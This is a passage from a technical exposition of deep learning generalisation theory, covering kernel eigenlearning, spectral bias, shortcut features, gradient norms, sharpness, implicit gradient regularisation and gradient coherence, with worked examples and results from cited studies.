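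Three groups found consistent answers by different routes. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, used random matrix theory. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, needed little more than linear algebra. On average, the model recovers the fraction

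s_i = λ_i / (λ_i + τ)

of c_i. The threshold τ is the effective regularisation, and it is the same for every eigenfunction. The model learns eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above τ and misses those with eigenvalues well below it. The value of τ is the positive solution of

Σ s_i + δ/τ = n.

The equation is self-consistent, because τ also appears inside every s_i. The ridge δ is a constant added to the diagonal of K, which stops the model from fitting its labels exactly. It is zero for a network trained to interpolation. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the average squared error on new noisy labels is

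[n / (n − Σ s_i²)] · [Σ (1 − s_i)² c_i² + σ²].

This example uses an invented kernel with ten eigenfunctions of eigenvalue 1 and a thousand of eigenvalue 0.001, with the ridge and noise set to zero. The target has a mean square of 1, so a model that always outputs zero has a test error of 1. The last two columns compare a target built from the ten large-eigenvalue functions with one built from the other thousand.

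| Examples | τ | Fraction learned, λ = 1 | Fraction learned, λ = 0.001 | Test error, large-eigenvalue target | Test error, small-eigenvalue target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.0007 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.92 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.70 |
| 200 | 0.0043 | 0.996 | 0.19 | under 0.0001 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.49 | under 0.0001 | 0.52 |

With 20 examples, the same kernel predicts one target almost perfectly, but on the other it does worse than a model that always outputs zero. On so few inputs, the small-eigenvalue functions are hard to distinguish from combinations of the large-eigenvalue ones, so the regression fits the labels with the wrong functions. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that without a ridge, the first examples raise the error on any eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is below Σλ_j²/(2Σλ_j), which is 0.45 here.

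If δ = 0, the fractions s_i add up to exactly n. In the row for 20 examples, the ten large eigenvalues contribute 9.2 to the total and the thousand small ones contribute the other 10.8. Simon, Dickens and colleagues call s_i the learnability of an eigenfunction and prove that the total is fixed. Their theorem is exact and holds for every training set and any complete set of orthogonal functions. Changing the kernel can therefore make some functions more learnable only by making others less so.

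Because total learnability is fixed, some targets take impractically many examples to learn. Parity, for example, is +1 or −1 depending on whether a string of d bits has an even or odd number of ones. For a fully connected network's tangent kernel and odd d, at least 2^(d−1) eigenfunctions are at least as learnable as parity. With n training examples, parity's learnability is therefore at most n/2^(d−1), and the squared error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². For 21 bits, reducing the error to a quarter of its starting value takes at least 524,288 examples.

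The first bracket in the error formula is the factor by which interpolation amplifies noise. With N equal eigenvalues it is 1/(1 − n/N), which is 2 when n is half of N and 100 when n is 99 per cent of N. This growth as n approaches N produces the peak in test error known as double descent. If the eigenvalues instead decay gradually, with the j-th falling as j^(−b) for b > 1, the factor settles at about b and there is no such peak. Lavie and colleagues describe such overfitting as tempered, meaning that the predictor is roughly right everywhere but interpolation clearly reduces its accuracy.

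Many eigenfunctions can also share one eigenvalue. Canatar and colleagues analyse inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, where a fully connected network's kernel has one eigenvalue for each polynomial degree. About D^k/k! eigenfunctions share the eigenvalue for degree k, so the network learns in stages. In 100 dimensions, learning the linear part of a target takes on the order of 100 examples, the quadratic part 5,000 and the cubic part 170,000. During each stage, the higher-degree parts of the target act as noise, while the kernel's smaller eigenvalues act as a ridge, so a model that interpolates can still be regularised.

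### Comparing the predictions with measurements

Canatar and colleagues used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and, in a second task, 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the leading eigenfunctions accounted for more of the 0-or-1 target, and test error on that task fell faster as the training set grew. The formula matched both error curves closely.

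These tests used kernel regression. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also trained actual networks, fully connected with four hidden layers of 500 units, on artificial targets and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The measured errors agreed well with the formula, and in one experiment they still did when the researchers narrowed the network to 20 units. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on 25-dimensional inputs. Its error followed the formula until the training set became large, when effects of finite width caused it to deviate.

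To use the formula, a researcher needs the eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients, which these authors estimated from large samples of labelled data. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues removed this requirement. As the ridge shrinks to zero, their estimate of test error becomes

n · yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)²,

where tr K⁻¹ is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues. It uses nothing but the training set. Two examples are far too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the arithmetic is instructive: the two-example model gets 0.04 for the labels (1, 1) and 3.24 for (1, −1). Random labels of +1 and −1 get at least 1 on average, no better than a constant output of zero. With a non-zero ridge and a Gaussian kernel, the estimate closely followed the true error on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s and on 1,000 examples from the Higgs particle-physics dataset, over a range of kernel widths and ridges.

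All three derivations of the error formula are approximate. Both Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues, assume that the eigenfunctions' values on random inputs behave like Gaussian variables with the same means and covariances. This assumption is false for real images, so the support for the formula on real data comes from experiments.

The theory also covers early stopping, which has much the same effect as a ridge. Simon, Dickens and colleagues identify two phases of training. At first, training time alone determines τ, so extra examples make no difference and the generalisation gap is small. Later, the size of the training set determines τ, so further training makes no difference and the gap is large. They compared a residual network on CIFAR-10 with kernel regression on MNIST, and in both cases the error curves for different training-set sizes overlapped at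 first and then separated. Because the two models learned different tasks, this similar pattern does not show that the kernel predicts the residual network's error.

### Spectral bias and the first steps of training

Directions with large eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn, as the table shows, and less training time. Both effects are called spectral bias. For common kernels and evenly spread inputs, the large eigenvalues belong to smooth, low-degree functions, so spectral bias is often described as a preference for simple functions.

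The bias in training speed also appears in networks that do not stay lazy. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network at first behaves like a linear model of its inputs. The proof assumes high-dimensional inputs whose coordinates are independent, or become so after a linear transformation. If training adjusts only the first layer, the width and the number of examples need only slightly exceed the input dimension d, so the network can have far fewer hidden units than training examples. For about d log d/η steps, up to a constant factor, its outputs stay close to the linear model's on both training and new inputs. When the second layer also trains, the linear model includes the length of the input as an extra feature, and some activation functions require a width above d².

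Independent inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so x·x′/d is close to zero. The proof expands the initial tangent kernel in powers of this small number, which gives a constant, a term proportional to x·x′ (the kernel of linear regression) and higher-order terms. The higher-order terms have much smaller eigenvalues, of order n/d^(1+a) for some small positive a, compared with n/d for the linear term. They therefore hardly affect the outputs until the network has largely fitted the linear part.

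Hu and colleagues tested this on a network with 256 hidden units, 50-dimensional inputs and 20,000 training examples. For the first 1,000 steps, the network's training and test losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's. After that, the network's losses fell further. Two networks with four hidden layers, one fully connected and one convolutional, behaved similarly when trained to distinguish cats from horses in downsized CIFAR-10 images.

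The initial kernel therefore predicts what such networks learn first, even if the kernel changes later. The theorem holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so early linear behaviour is not a sign of good generalisation. When examples far outnumber input dimensions, a linear model can fit only a small part of random labels, so the generalisation gap stays small early in training whether or not the labels are related to the inputs.

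### Checking the premises

How much the kernel can change before the predictions fail depends on the network. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a theorem that, with enough width and a suitable initialisation, a two-layer ReLU network's test error stays within any chosen tolerance of the kernel predictor's throughout training. Good agreement on small tasks at a width of 500, or even 20, suggests that the theorem requires more width than necessary. But the standard image classifiers that Chizat and colleagues trained were far from lazy, so we cannot expect their initial kernels to predict their test error. Simon, Dickens and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar formulas accurately predicted kernel regression with the empirical tangent kernels of residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. This supports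 the formulas for realistic kernels but does not show whether the networks themselves behave like kernel regression.

A fixed kernel also predicts low test error only if most of the target lies along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. The theory takes the target's coefficients on these eigenfunctions as given. It can use them to show that separating 0s from 1s is easier than separating 8s from 9s, but it does not explain why the labels people give to photographs should match the leading eigenfunctions of a random network's kernel. The explanation is not circular, because the kernel is fixed without using any labels and the match could have failed, as it does for parity. Kernel-target alignment measures how well a kernel matches a target.

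Finally, the formulas assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. The eigenfunctions depend on that distribution, so a feature can have a large eigenvalue simply because it is common in the training set. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses this to explain shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. A standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset in which 95 per cent of the training photographs of waterbirds have water in the background.

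One analysis uses a linear network, whose tangent kernel is proportional to x·x′, and inputs that form several clusters. Cluster k contains a share p_k of the data, and its centre is at distance 1 from the origin, at right angles to the other centres. The average variance within clusters is s in each direction. The direction towards cluster k then has eigenvalue s + p_k, and after training on the squared loss its weight in the output is p_k/(s + p_k), with a sign that matches the cluster's label. Large clusters therefore dominate both the early steps and the final predictor.

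Suppose two large clusters, one for each label, each hold 47.5 per cent of the data, two small ones each hold 2.5 per cent, and s = 0.1. The weights are 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.2 for the small ones. If each cluster is Gaussian, the trained model misclassifies 1.5 per cent of inputs from the large clusters and 30 per cent from the small ones. Its error rate is 2.9 per cent on new data with the training proportions, but 15.7 per cent if all four clusters are equally common, and a correct prediction of the first rate would not reveal the second. If s were zero, all the weights would be 1, so the imbalance after training depends on the spread within clusters as well as on their sizes.

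Researchers had attributed shortcuts to the cross-entropy loss, which pushes a classifier to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. Lim and colleagues show that in linear networks the imbalance also occurs with the squared loss and persists when large outputs are penalised to control the margin.

To test larger models, the researchers used a pretrained residual network on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour. On 500 training images, the empirical tangent kernel was more closely aligned with the shortcut labels than with the true ones. The network's test predictions also matched the shortcut labels more often, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen those labels by inspecting the predictions. In an altered version of MNIST, where a patch in the corner indicated the label, alignment with the shortcut rose as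 the patch grew from 1 to 49 pixels.

A large eigenvalue is still an imperfect warning sign. In the linear model, moving a cluster's centre further from the origin always raises the eigenvalue, but beyond a certain distance, moving it further lowers the weight in the trained output. The kernel's spectrum can therefore show which feature the network will learn fastest without showing how much the trained network relies on it.

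## Gradient norms and what they measure

Papers on generalisation use "gradient norm" for several different quantities:

- The norm of the loss gradient, ‖∇L‖, depends on the labels and shrinks as the network fits them.
- The norm of the output gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖, measures how strongly the output on x responds to the parameters. Its square is k(x, x), so the squared norms on the training inputs are the diagonal of K, and they add up to its trace, tr K.
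- The norm of the input gradient, ‖∇ₓf(x)‖, measures how fast the output changes as the input x changes.

Sharpness is a measure of curvature, but it belongs with the gradient norms because it depends on the output gradients. The table gives values for the two-example model, whose initial output is zero.

| Quantity | Labels (1, 1): start | Labels (1, 1): end | Labels (1, −1): start | Labels (1, −1): end |
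|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the loss gradient | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trace of K | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sharpness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### The loss gradient

The loss gradient is (1/n) Σ r_i ∇f(x_i), so its squared norm is a double sum over pairs of examples:

‖∇L‖² = (1/n²) Σ Σ r_i r_j k(x_i, x_j) = rᵀKr / n².

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derive the same expression in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, up to the scaling of the loss. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm, rᵀKr / n², where K is the kernel at that moment.

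If the residual lies along one eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, then ‖∇L‖² = 2λL/n. For a given loss, a large gradient therefore means the residual lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which a fixed kernel learns quickly and from few examples. In the two-example model, the initial loss is 0.5 for both labellings, but the squared gradient norm is nine times as large for the easier labels (1, 1).

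This ordering reverses at about t = 1.4, because the squared norm decays as 0.9 exp(−1.8t) for the easier labels, (1, 1), and as 0.1 exp(−0.2t) for (1, −1). Both norms eventually decay to zero, as the norm does for any network that interpolates its training data, including one trained on random labels. A report that small gradients go with good generalisation therefore means little unless it states when the researchers measured the gradients.

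### Output gradients and sharpness

Differentiating the squared loss twice gives its Hessian:

∇²L = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ + (1/n) Σ r_i ∇²f(x_i).

The second sum is zero at interpolation because every residual is zero. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients. The first sum is then JᵀJ/n, and K is JJᵀ. If Kv = λv, multiplying by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so JᵀJ and K have the same non-zero eigenvalues. At interpolation, the sharpness is therefore the largest eigenvalue of K divided by n, and the trace of the Hessian is the average squared norm of the output gradients.

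In the lazy regime the kernel K hardly changes during training, so all interpolating solutions near the initialisation are about equally sharp, whatever labels they fit. Sharpness therefore cannot explain why a network in this regime generalises when trained on true labels but not when trained on random ones. Any relation between sharpness and test error has to come from changes in the kernel during training or from comparing networks with different kernels.

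The identity also depends on the squared loss. With cross-entropy, a classifier that already gets every training example right can lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the classifier's sharpness then keeps falling towards zero, even though its classifications stay the same.

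### The rescaling objection

The model f = abx has parameters a and b. At x = 1, the gradient of its output with respect to them is (b, a), with squared norm a² + b². The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f = x, so they have the same test error on any data, but their squared gradient norms at x = 1 are 2 and 100.01.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this objection for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. They prove that, for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, some rescaling produces an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp. Rescaling also changes the loss gradient away from a minimum. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) adds that rescaling can change the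 correlation between flatness and generalisation arbitrarily. Rescaling does not change the input gradient, which depends only on the function and is ab = 1 for both settings in the example.

Starting every run from the same initialisation resolves part of the objection. Gradient flow on this model keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with a = b > 0 and learns f = x must end at (1, 1). Only a run that starts with a² − b² = 99.99 can end at (10, 0.1). With a shared starting point, the learned function determines the norm, so comparing norms can be meaningful. This reasoning does not apply to runs that differ in architecture or in the scale of their initial weights. Finite steps also weaken it, because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r²x², so two learning rates can lead to the same function with different norms.

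Another answer is to use a measure that rescaling cannot change. Andriushchenko and colleagues use adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, the derivatives b and a both become ab, and their squares add up to 2 for both settings. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) instead treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point and defines curvature on the resulting space. At interpolation, the trace of the Hessian on this space is still the average squared norm of the output gradients, measured on the same space.

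### From the output gradient to the input gradient

The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If u is the gradient of the output with respect to Wx, then the gradient with respect to W has norm ‖u‖‖x‖, and the input gradient is Wᵀu. Therefore

‖∇ₓf(x)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W f(x)‖ / ‖x‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Small output gradients on the training set, together with a moderate first layer, imply that the function changes slowly around the training inputs.

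Miyagawa uses a version of this inequality to connect the learning rate to generalisation:

1. Suppose stochastic gradient descent with batch size B is stable near an interpolating solution, in the sense that a step does not increase the expected squared size of a small disturbance. Then the average squared output-gradient norm is at most 2B/η.
2. The inequality turns this into a limit on the average squared input gradient.
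3. A new input close to a training input must then get a similar output.

Miyagawa checked the first step on a ReLU network with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 were stable, and all 11 satisfied the limit. The third step is the most demanding because new inputs must lie close to training inputs, which can require a very large training set in high dimensions. Labels matter in this argument because fitting two neighbouring inputs with opposite labels forces the function to be steep.

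### Bounds that add up gradients along the path

Stability can also mean that replacing one training example barely changes the result of learning, which implies a small expected generalisation gap. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) lists several bounds based on this kind of stability. A well-known one, by Hardt and colleagues, applies to stochastic gradient descent whose learning rate at step t is at most c/t. After T steps on n training examples, the gap is at most of order T^(βc/(1+βc))/n, where β limits how fast the gradients can change. The proof uses a worst-case limit on the gradients' size, so the bound does not depend on the measured gradients.

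Measured gradients enter if the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each step. Replacing one example changes a step by an amount that depends on that example's gradient, and sufficiently large noise hides the change. *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* (2022) cites a bound of the form

(c/n) √(Σ η_t² g_t / σ_t²),

where c is a constant, g_t is the expected squared gradient norm at step t and σ_t is the size of the noise. *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) derives a related bound from the information that the final parameters contain about the training data. With batches of one example, it can depend on the average squared norm of the per-example loss gradients, which for the squared loss is (1/n) Σ r_i² k(x_i, x_i).

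Under gradient flow, the integral over training of ‖∇L‖², the squared norm of the full loss gradient, equals the total fall in the loss, which is 0.5 for both labellings in the two-example model. The integral of the per-example average is 0.56 for the labels (1, 1) and 5 for (1, −1), because the residuals shrink more slowly for the harder labels. For a fixed kernel with equal diagonal entries k_0 and zero initial output, this integral is k_0 yᵀK⁻¹y/2, which contains the same label-dependent quantity as the bound of Arora and colleagues. The calculation leaves out the added noise, but it shows how a sum of gradient norms along the path can distinguish easy labels from hard ones when the final norm cannot.

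Adding up gradient sizes is still a crude measure, because even a large gradient reveals little about a particular training set if other samples of the same data would have produced nearly the same gradient. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019) therefore predicts the training path from a random subset of the data. Its bound depends on the mismatch between the actual gradients and those predicted from the subset, which is typically orders of magnitude smaller than the squared gradient norms.

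*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) bounds the generalisation error of SGD without added noise, using the variance of the gradients along the path, their sensitivity to small changes in the parameters, and the sensitivity of the final output. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) notes that the variance usually vanishes during training while the sensitivity of the gradients does not. That sensitivity is a form of curvature, so flatness also affects these bounds. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) uses flatness to tighten them, and recovers stability bounds for gradient descent on convex problems with bounded gradients. Bounds that sum over steps can also grow for as long as training continues. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*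 (2023) avoids this for noisy training by using a stability measure, which it presents as more closely related to generalisation than the gradient norm.

Kharel and colleagues analyse the end of training instead of the path. They add a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the squared loss and count the directions in which the trained network can follow its labels. If the second sum in the Hessian is negligible, the count is

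D = Σ (μ_j / (μ_j + λ))²,

where μ_j are the eigenvalues of K/n after training. With bounded training loss, the expected gap is at most of order √(D/n) when D is no larger than about n. In the two-example model with λ = 0.1, D is 1.06 for both labellings. A network that learns features can do better, since training may concentrate its kernel on fewer directions. The theorem covers new noisy labels on the same inputs, however, and says nothing about new inputs.

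These results are all upper bounds on the generalisation gap, so a network with a smaller bound can still have a larger gap. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) notes that most generalisation bounds are numerically vacuous on real networks.

### Finite steps act like a gradient penalty

Barrett and Dherin found that ordinary gradient descent already behaves as if the loss included a penalty on the gradient norm. Following gradient flow for a time η moves the parameters by −η∇L + (η²/2)∇²L∇L, up to terms of order η³. A gradient descent step moves them by −η∇L only. Gradient flow reproduces the step more accurately if it follows the modified loss

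L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

because the gradient of the extra term is (η/2)∇²L∇L, which cancels the unwanted movement. The error over one step is then of order η³ instead of η². Barrett and Dherin call this effect implicit gradient regularisation.

For the squared loss, the extra term is (η/4n²) rᵀKr. It vanishes at interpolation, so it changes the path training takes but not the set of interpolating solutions. In a linearised network, full-batch gradient descent reaches the same interpolating solution at any stable learning rate. The term can therefore affect the final function only if the kernel changes or training stops early.

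In the model f = abx, the interpolating solutions form a curve, and Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led to points on the curve with smaller a² + b². This happens because each finite step shrinks a² − b². The example demonstrates the bias towards small output gradients, but the bias has no effect on test error here because all these points define the same function.

They also trained fully connected networks of 50 to 1,600 units per layer on MNIST, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Larger networks and those trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. This is a correlation across runs, and the learning rate may affect accuracy other than by shrinking the gradients. Their measure divides the squared gradient norm by the number of parameters, which accounts for some of its decrease with network size.

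To separate the penalty from the learning rate, Barrett and Dherin added μ‖∇L‖² to the loss of a residual network on CIFAR-10, which raised test accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. This is better evidence of a causal effect, although they present it as an initial demonstration. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) compares real training steps with the path of gradient flow on 10,000 MNIST images to recover the known coefficient of the implicit penalty. It does not retest all the claims about generalisation.

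### Explicit penalties and the early phase of training

A penalty on ‖∇L‖² requires the gradient of a gradient. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes computing it either by differentiating through the gradient calculation or by taking the difference between gradients at two nearby points. Some methods penalise ‖∇L‖ without squaring it. This is close to minimising sharpness in the worst direction, because a small parameter change of length ρ can raise the loss by about ρ‖∇L‖ away from a minimum.

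*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) contains the most detailed comparison of penalties. It studies the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared norm of the per-example loss gradient when labels are sampled from the network's predicted probabilities instead of taken from the data. In the squared-loss version, random errors of variance 1 replace the residuals, and the trace is tr K/n.

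In residual networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, runs whose trace was large in the first two to seven passes through the data ended with lower test accuracy. Those runs differed in learning rate, so the researchers next trained networks at a learning rate 10 to 30 times lower than the best one and added penalties. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Best rate | Low rate | Low rate, input-gradient penalty | Low rate, loss-gradient penalty | Low rate, Fisher penalty |
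|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, TinyImageNet | 54.67 | 52.57 | 52.79 | 56.44 | 56.73 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86 | 36.86 | 45.26 | 47.35 | 49.87 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94 | 71.32 | 75.68 | 75.73 | 79.66 |

The Fisher penalty more than made up for the low learning rate in all three. On CIFAR-100, however, a wide residual network reached higher accuracy with the input-gradient penalty (58.68 per cent) than with the Fisher penalty (57.05 per cent). Much of the loss in accuracy remained when the penalty began late in training. At the best learning rate and with data augmentation, the Fisher penalty raised VGG-11 from 59.82 to 65.08 per cent on CIFAR-100, but a densely connected network stayed at about 74 per cent.

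One possible reason is that the penalty slows the fitting of wrong labels. When Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels, VGG-11 scored 41.74 per cent without the penalty and 60.18 with it. The penalty slowed learning more on the mislabelled examples, which had larger gradients than the clean ones.

These experiments show that the penalties improve some networks, but they do not prove that a high learning rate works the same way, because a penalty on gradients changes the whole path of training. The improvement also depends on the network leaving the lazy regime, at least for the squared loss, because tr K is constant in a linearised network and penalising it would do nothing.

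### Comparisons across many networks

Jiang and colleagues tested whether such quantities predict the generalisation gap in ordinary training. Their main set has 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. They stopped training each network at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, so that differences in training fit would not predict the gap. The table shows rank correlations with the gap. Near the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, so the variance of the gradients nearly equals their average squared norm.

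| Measure | All networks | Only learning rate varies | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.762 | 0.824 |
| Gradient variance at the end | 0.311 | 0.427 | 0.141 |
| Gradient variance after one pass through the data | 0.070 | 0.376 | −0.517 |

Jiang and colleagues considered the result for final gradient variance surprisingly good because the correlation was positive for every setting they varied. For early variance, the direction of the relation depends on the setting. Networks with larger early gradients generalise worse across learning rates, in line with what Jastrzębski and colleagues found for the related Fisher trace, but better across depths. A study that varies only the learning rate can therefore find a strong predictor that fails when the architecture changes.

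Dziugaite and colleagues objected to averaging over settings, because an average can hide complete failures. They compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted which network had the larger gap. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it was wrong with every random seed. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Width was hard to judge because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in the gap larger than the noise between runs.

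Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness, which rescaling cannot change, on larger models. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, so rescaling was only part of the reason sharpness predicts generalisation poorly. Across their experiments, sharpness tended to vary with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others.

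More recently, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied which examples benefit from low sharpness. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10. When the sharpness reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, they split the run into two copies. They kept the learning rate the same in one, which held the sharpness near that limit, and halved it in the other, which allowed the sharpness to rise.

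The copy held at lower sharpness learned faster on mislabelled images and on images shifted far from the centre of their class, but more slowly on typical images and those near the class boundary. When the researchers shifted images equally far in random directions, the images' gradients no longer aligned with the direction of greatest curvature, and the advantage for shifted images almost disappeared. The pattern also appeared in convolutional and residual networks, but weakened as the number of classes grew. If this pattern holds more widely, limiting sharpness will lower test error only when the examples it favours are useful for the test data, which cannot be judged from a single measure of a solution's sharpness.

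## Alignment between the gradients of different examples

Two training sets can produce per-example loss gradients of the same lengths and still train very differently, because the gradients may point the same way or cancel. The loss gradient of example i is g_i = r_i ∇f(x_i; θ). A small step of −ηg_i in the parameters lowers the loss on example i and changes the loss on example j by about −η g_i·g_j, so it lowers the loss on j if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. Several researchers have argued that networks generalise when steps that lower the loss on one training example also lower it on others, because the same steps then lower the loss on unseen examples.

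### Ways to measure agreement

For n examples, the common measures are:

- The mean inner product averages g_i·g_j over all pairs of different examples.
- Cosine stiffness, from Fort and colleagues, averages the cosine g_i·g_j / (‖g_i‖‖g_j‖) over the same pairs.
- Gradient diversity, from Yin and colleagues (2018), is Σ‖g_i‖² / ‖Σg_i‖². It is low when the gradients agree.
- Gradient confusion, from Sankararaman and colleagues (2019), is the smallest inner product of any pair.
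- Coherence, which Chatterjee and Zielinski define in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), is α = ‖ḡ‖² / mean(‖g_i‖²), where ḡ is the mean gradient. They usually report nα.
- Ω, which Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur define in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020), is the mean inner product divided by the square of the mean norm.

The quantity nα estimates how many examples a step along one example's gradient helps, counting that example. It is n if all the gradients are identical, 1 if they are all at right angles to each other, and 0 if they add up to zero. The table compares the measures on single pairs. Gradient confusion has no column because, for one pair, it equals the inner product.

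| Pair of gradients | Inner product | Cosine | Diversity | Coherence nα | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| (10, 0) and (8, 6) | 80 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) and (8, 6) | 8 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every inner product by 100 but does not change the ratios. The cosine does not depend on gradient length, so an example that the network has almost fitted counts as much as one it gets badly wrong. Coherence and Ω fall when one gradient is much longer than the other, because the longer one dominates the update. Diversity varies most when gradients nearly cancel, which Mehta and colleagues call rare in high dimensions. In a large training set, a single conflicting pair can determine gradient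 confusion.

Mehta and colleagues calculated Ω separately for each class and averaged the results. They also measured gradient diversity over all examples together, but it did not correlate with generalisation in their experiments. Since nα is the reciprocal of diversity, this negative result also counts against coherence measured across all classes.

### Alignment under a fixed kernel

For the squared loss, the inner product of two loss gradients is

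g_i·g_j = r_i r_j K_ij.

In the lazy regime, the kernel K is constant during training. The cosine between the gradients of examples i and j is K_ij / √(K_ii K_jj), multiplied by −1 if their residuals have opposite signs, so it changes only when a residual changes sign.

In the two-example model, the initial cosine is +0.8 for the labels (1, 1) and −0.8 for (1, −1), as in the first and last rows of the table. The inputs and the network are the same in both cases, so the difference in sign comes from the labels alone. During training, the inner products decay as 0.8 exp(−1.8t) and −0.8 exp(−0.2t) respectively, while the cosines do not change.

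Coherence also has a simple form here. If every diagonal entry of K equals k_0, then

nα = rᵀKr / (k_0 rᵀr).

Coherence is the average of the eigenvalues of K, each weighted by the share of the squared residual along its eigenvector, divided by k_0. It is 1.8 for the first labelling and 0.2 for the second. Under gradient flow, the residual shrinks fastest along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the average moves towards the smaller eigenvalues and coherence can only fall or stay constant. If coherence rises under these conditions, the kernel must have changed.

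A network whose initial outputs are far too high can begin training with high coherence even when its labels are random, because the gradient step for every example initially lowers the outputs. For example, suppose the kernel for 100 examples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. If the initial outputs are all too high by the same amount, nα is 50.5. If the residuals are instead random values of +1 and −1, nα averages 1.

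### From agreement to generalisation

The argument that alignment explains generalisation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A step on one example lowers another's loss in proportion to the inner product of their gradients.
2. If training examples agree with one another, they also agree with unseen examples.
3. The agreement persists along the training path.
4. The steps that fit the training set therefore lower the test loss as well.

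The first-order formula for the change in loss is accurate for small steps. In the two-example model with labels (1, 1), it predicts that a step on the first example with η = 0.1 will lower the loss on the second from 0.5 to 0.42, and the actual loss is 0.423. With η = 1 it predicts an impossible loss of −0.3, while the actual loss is 0.02. Large steps can overshoot, so agreement between gradients does not guarantee a lower loss.

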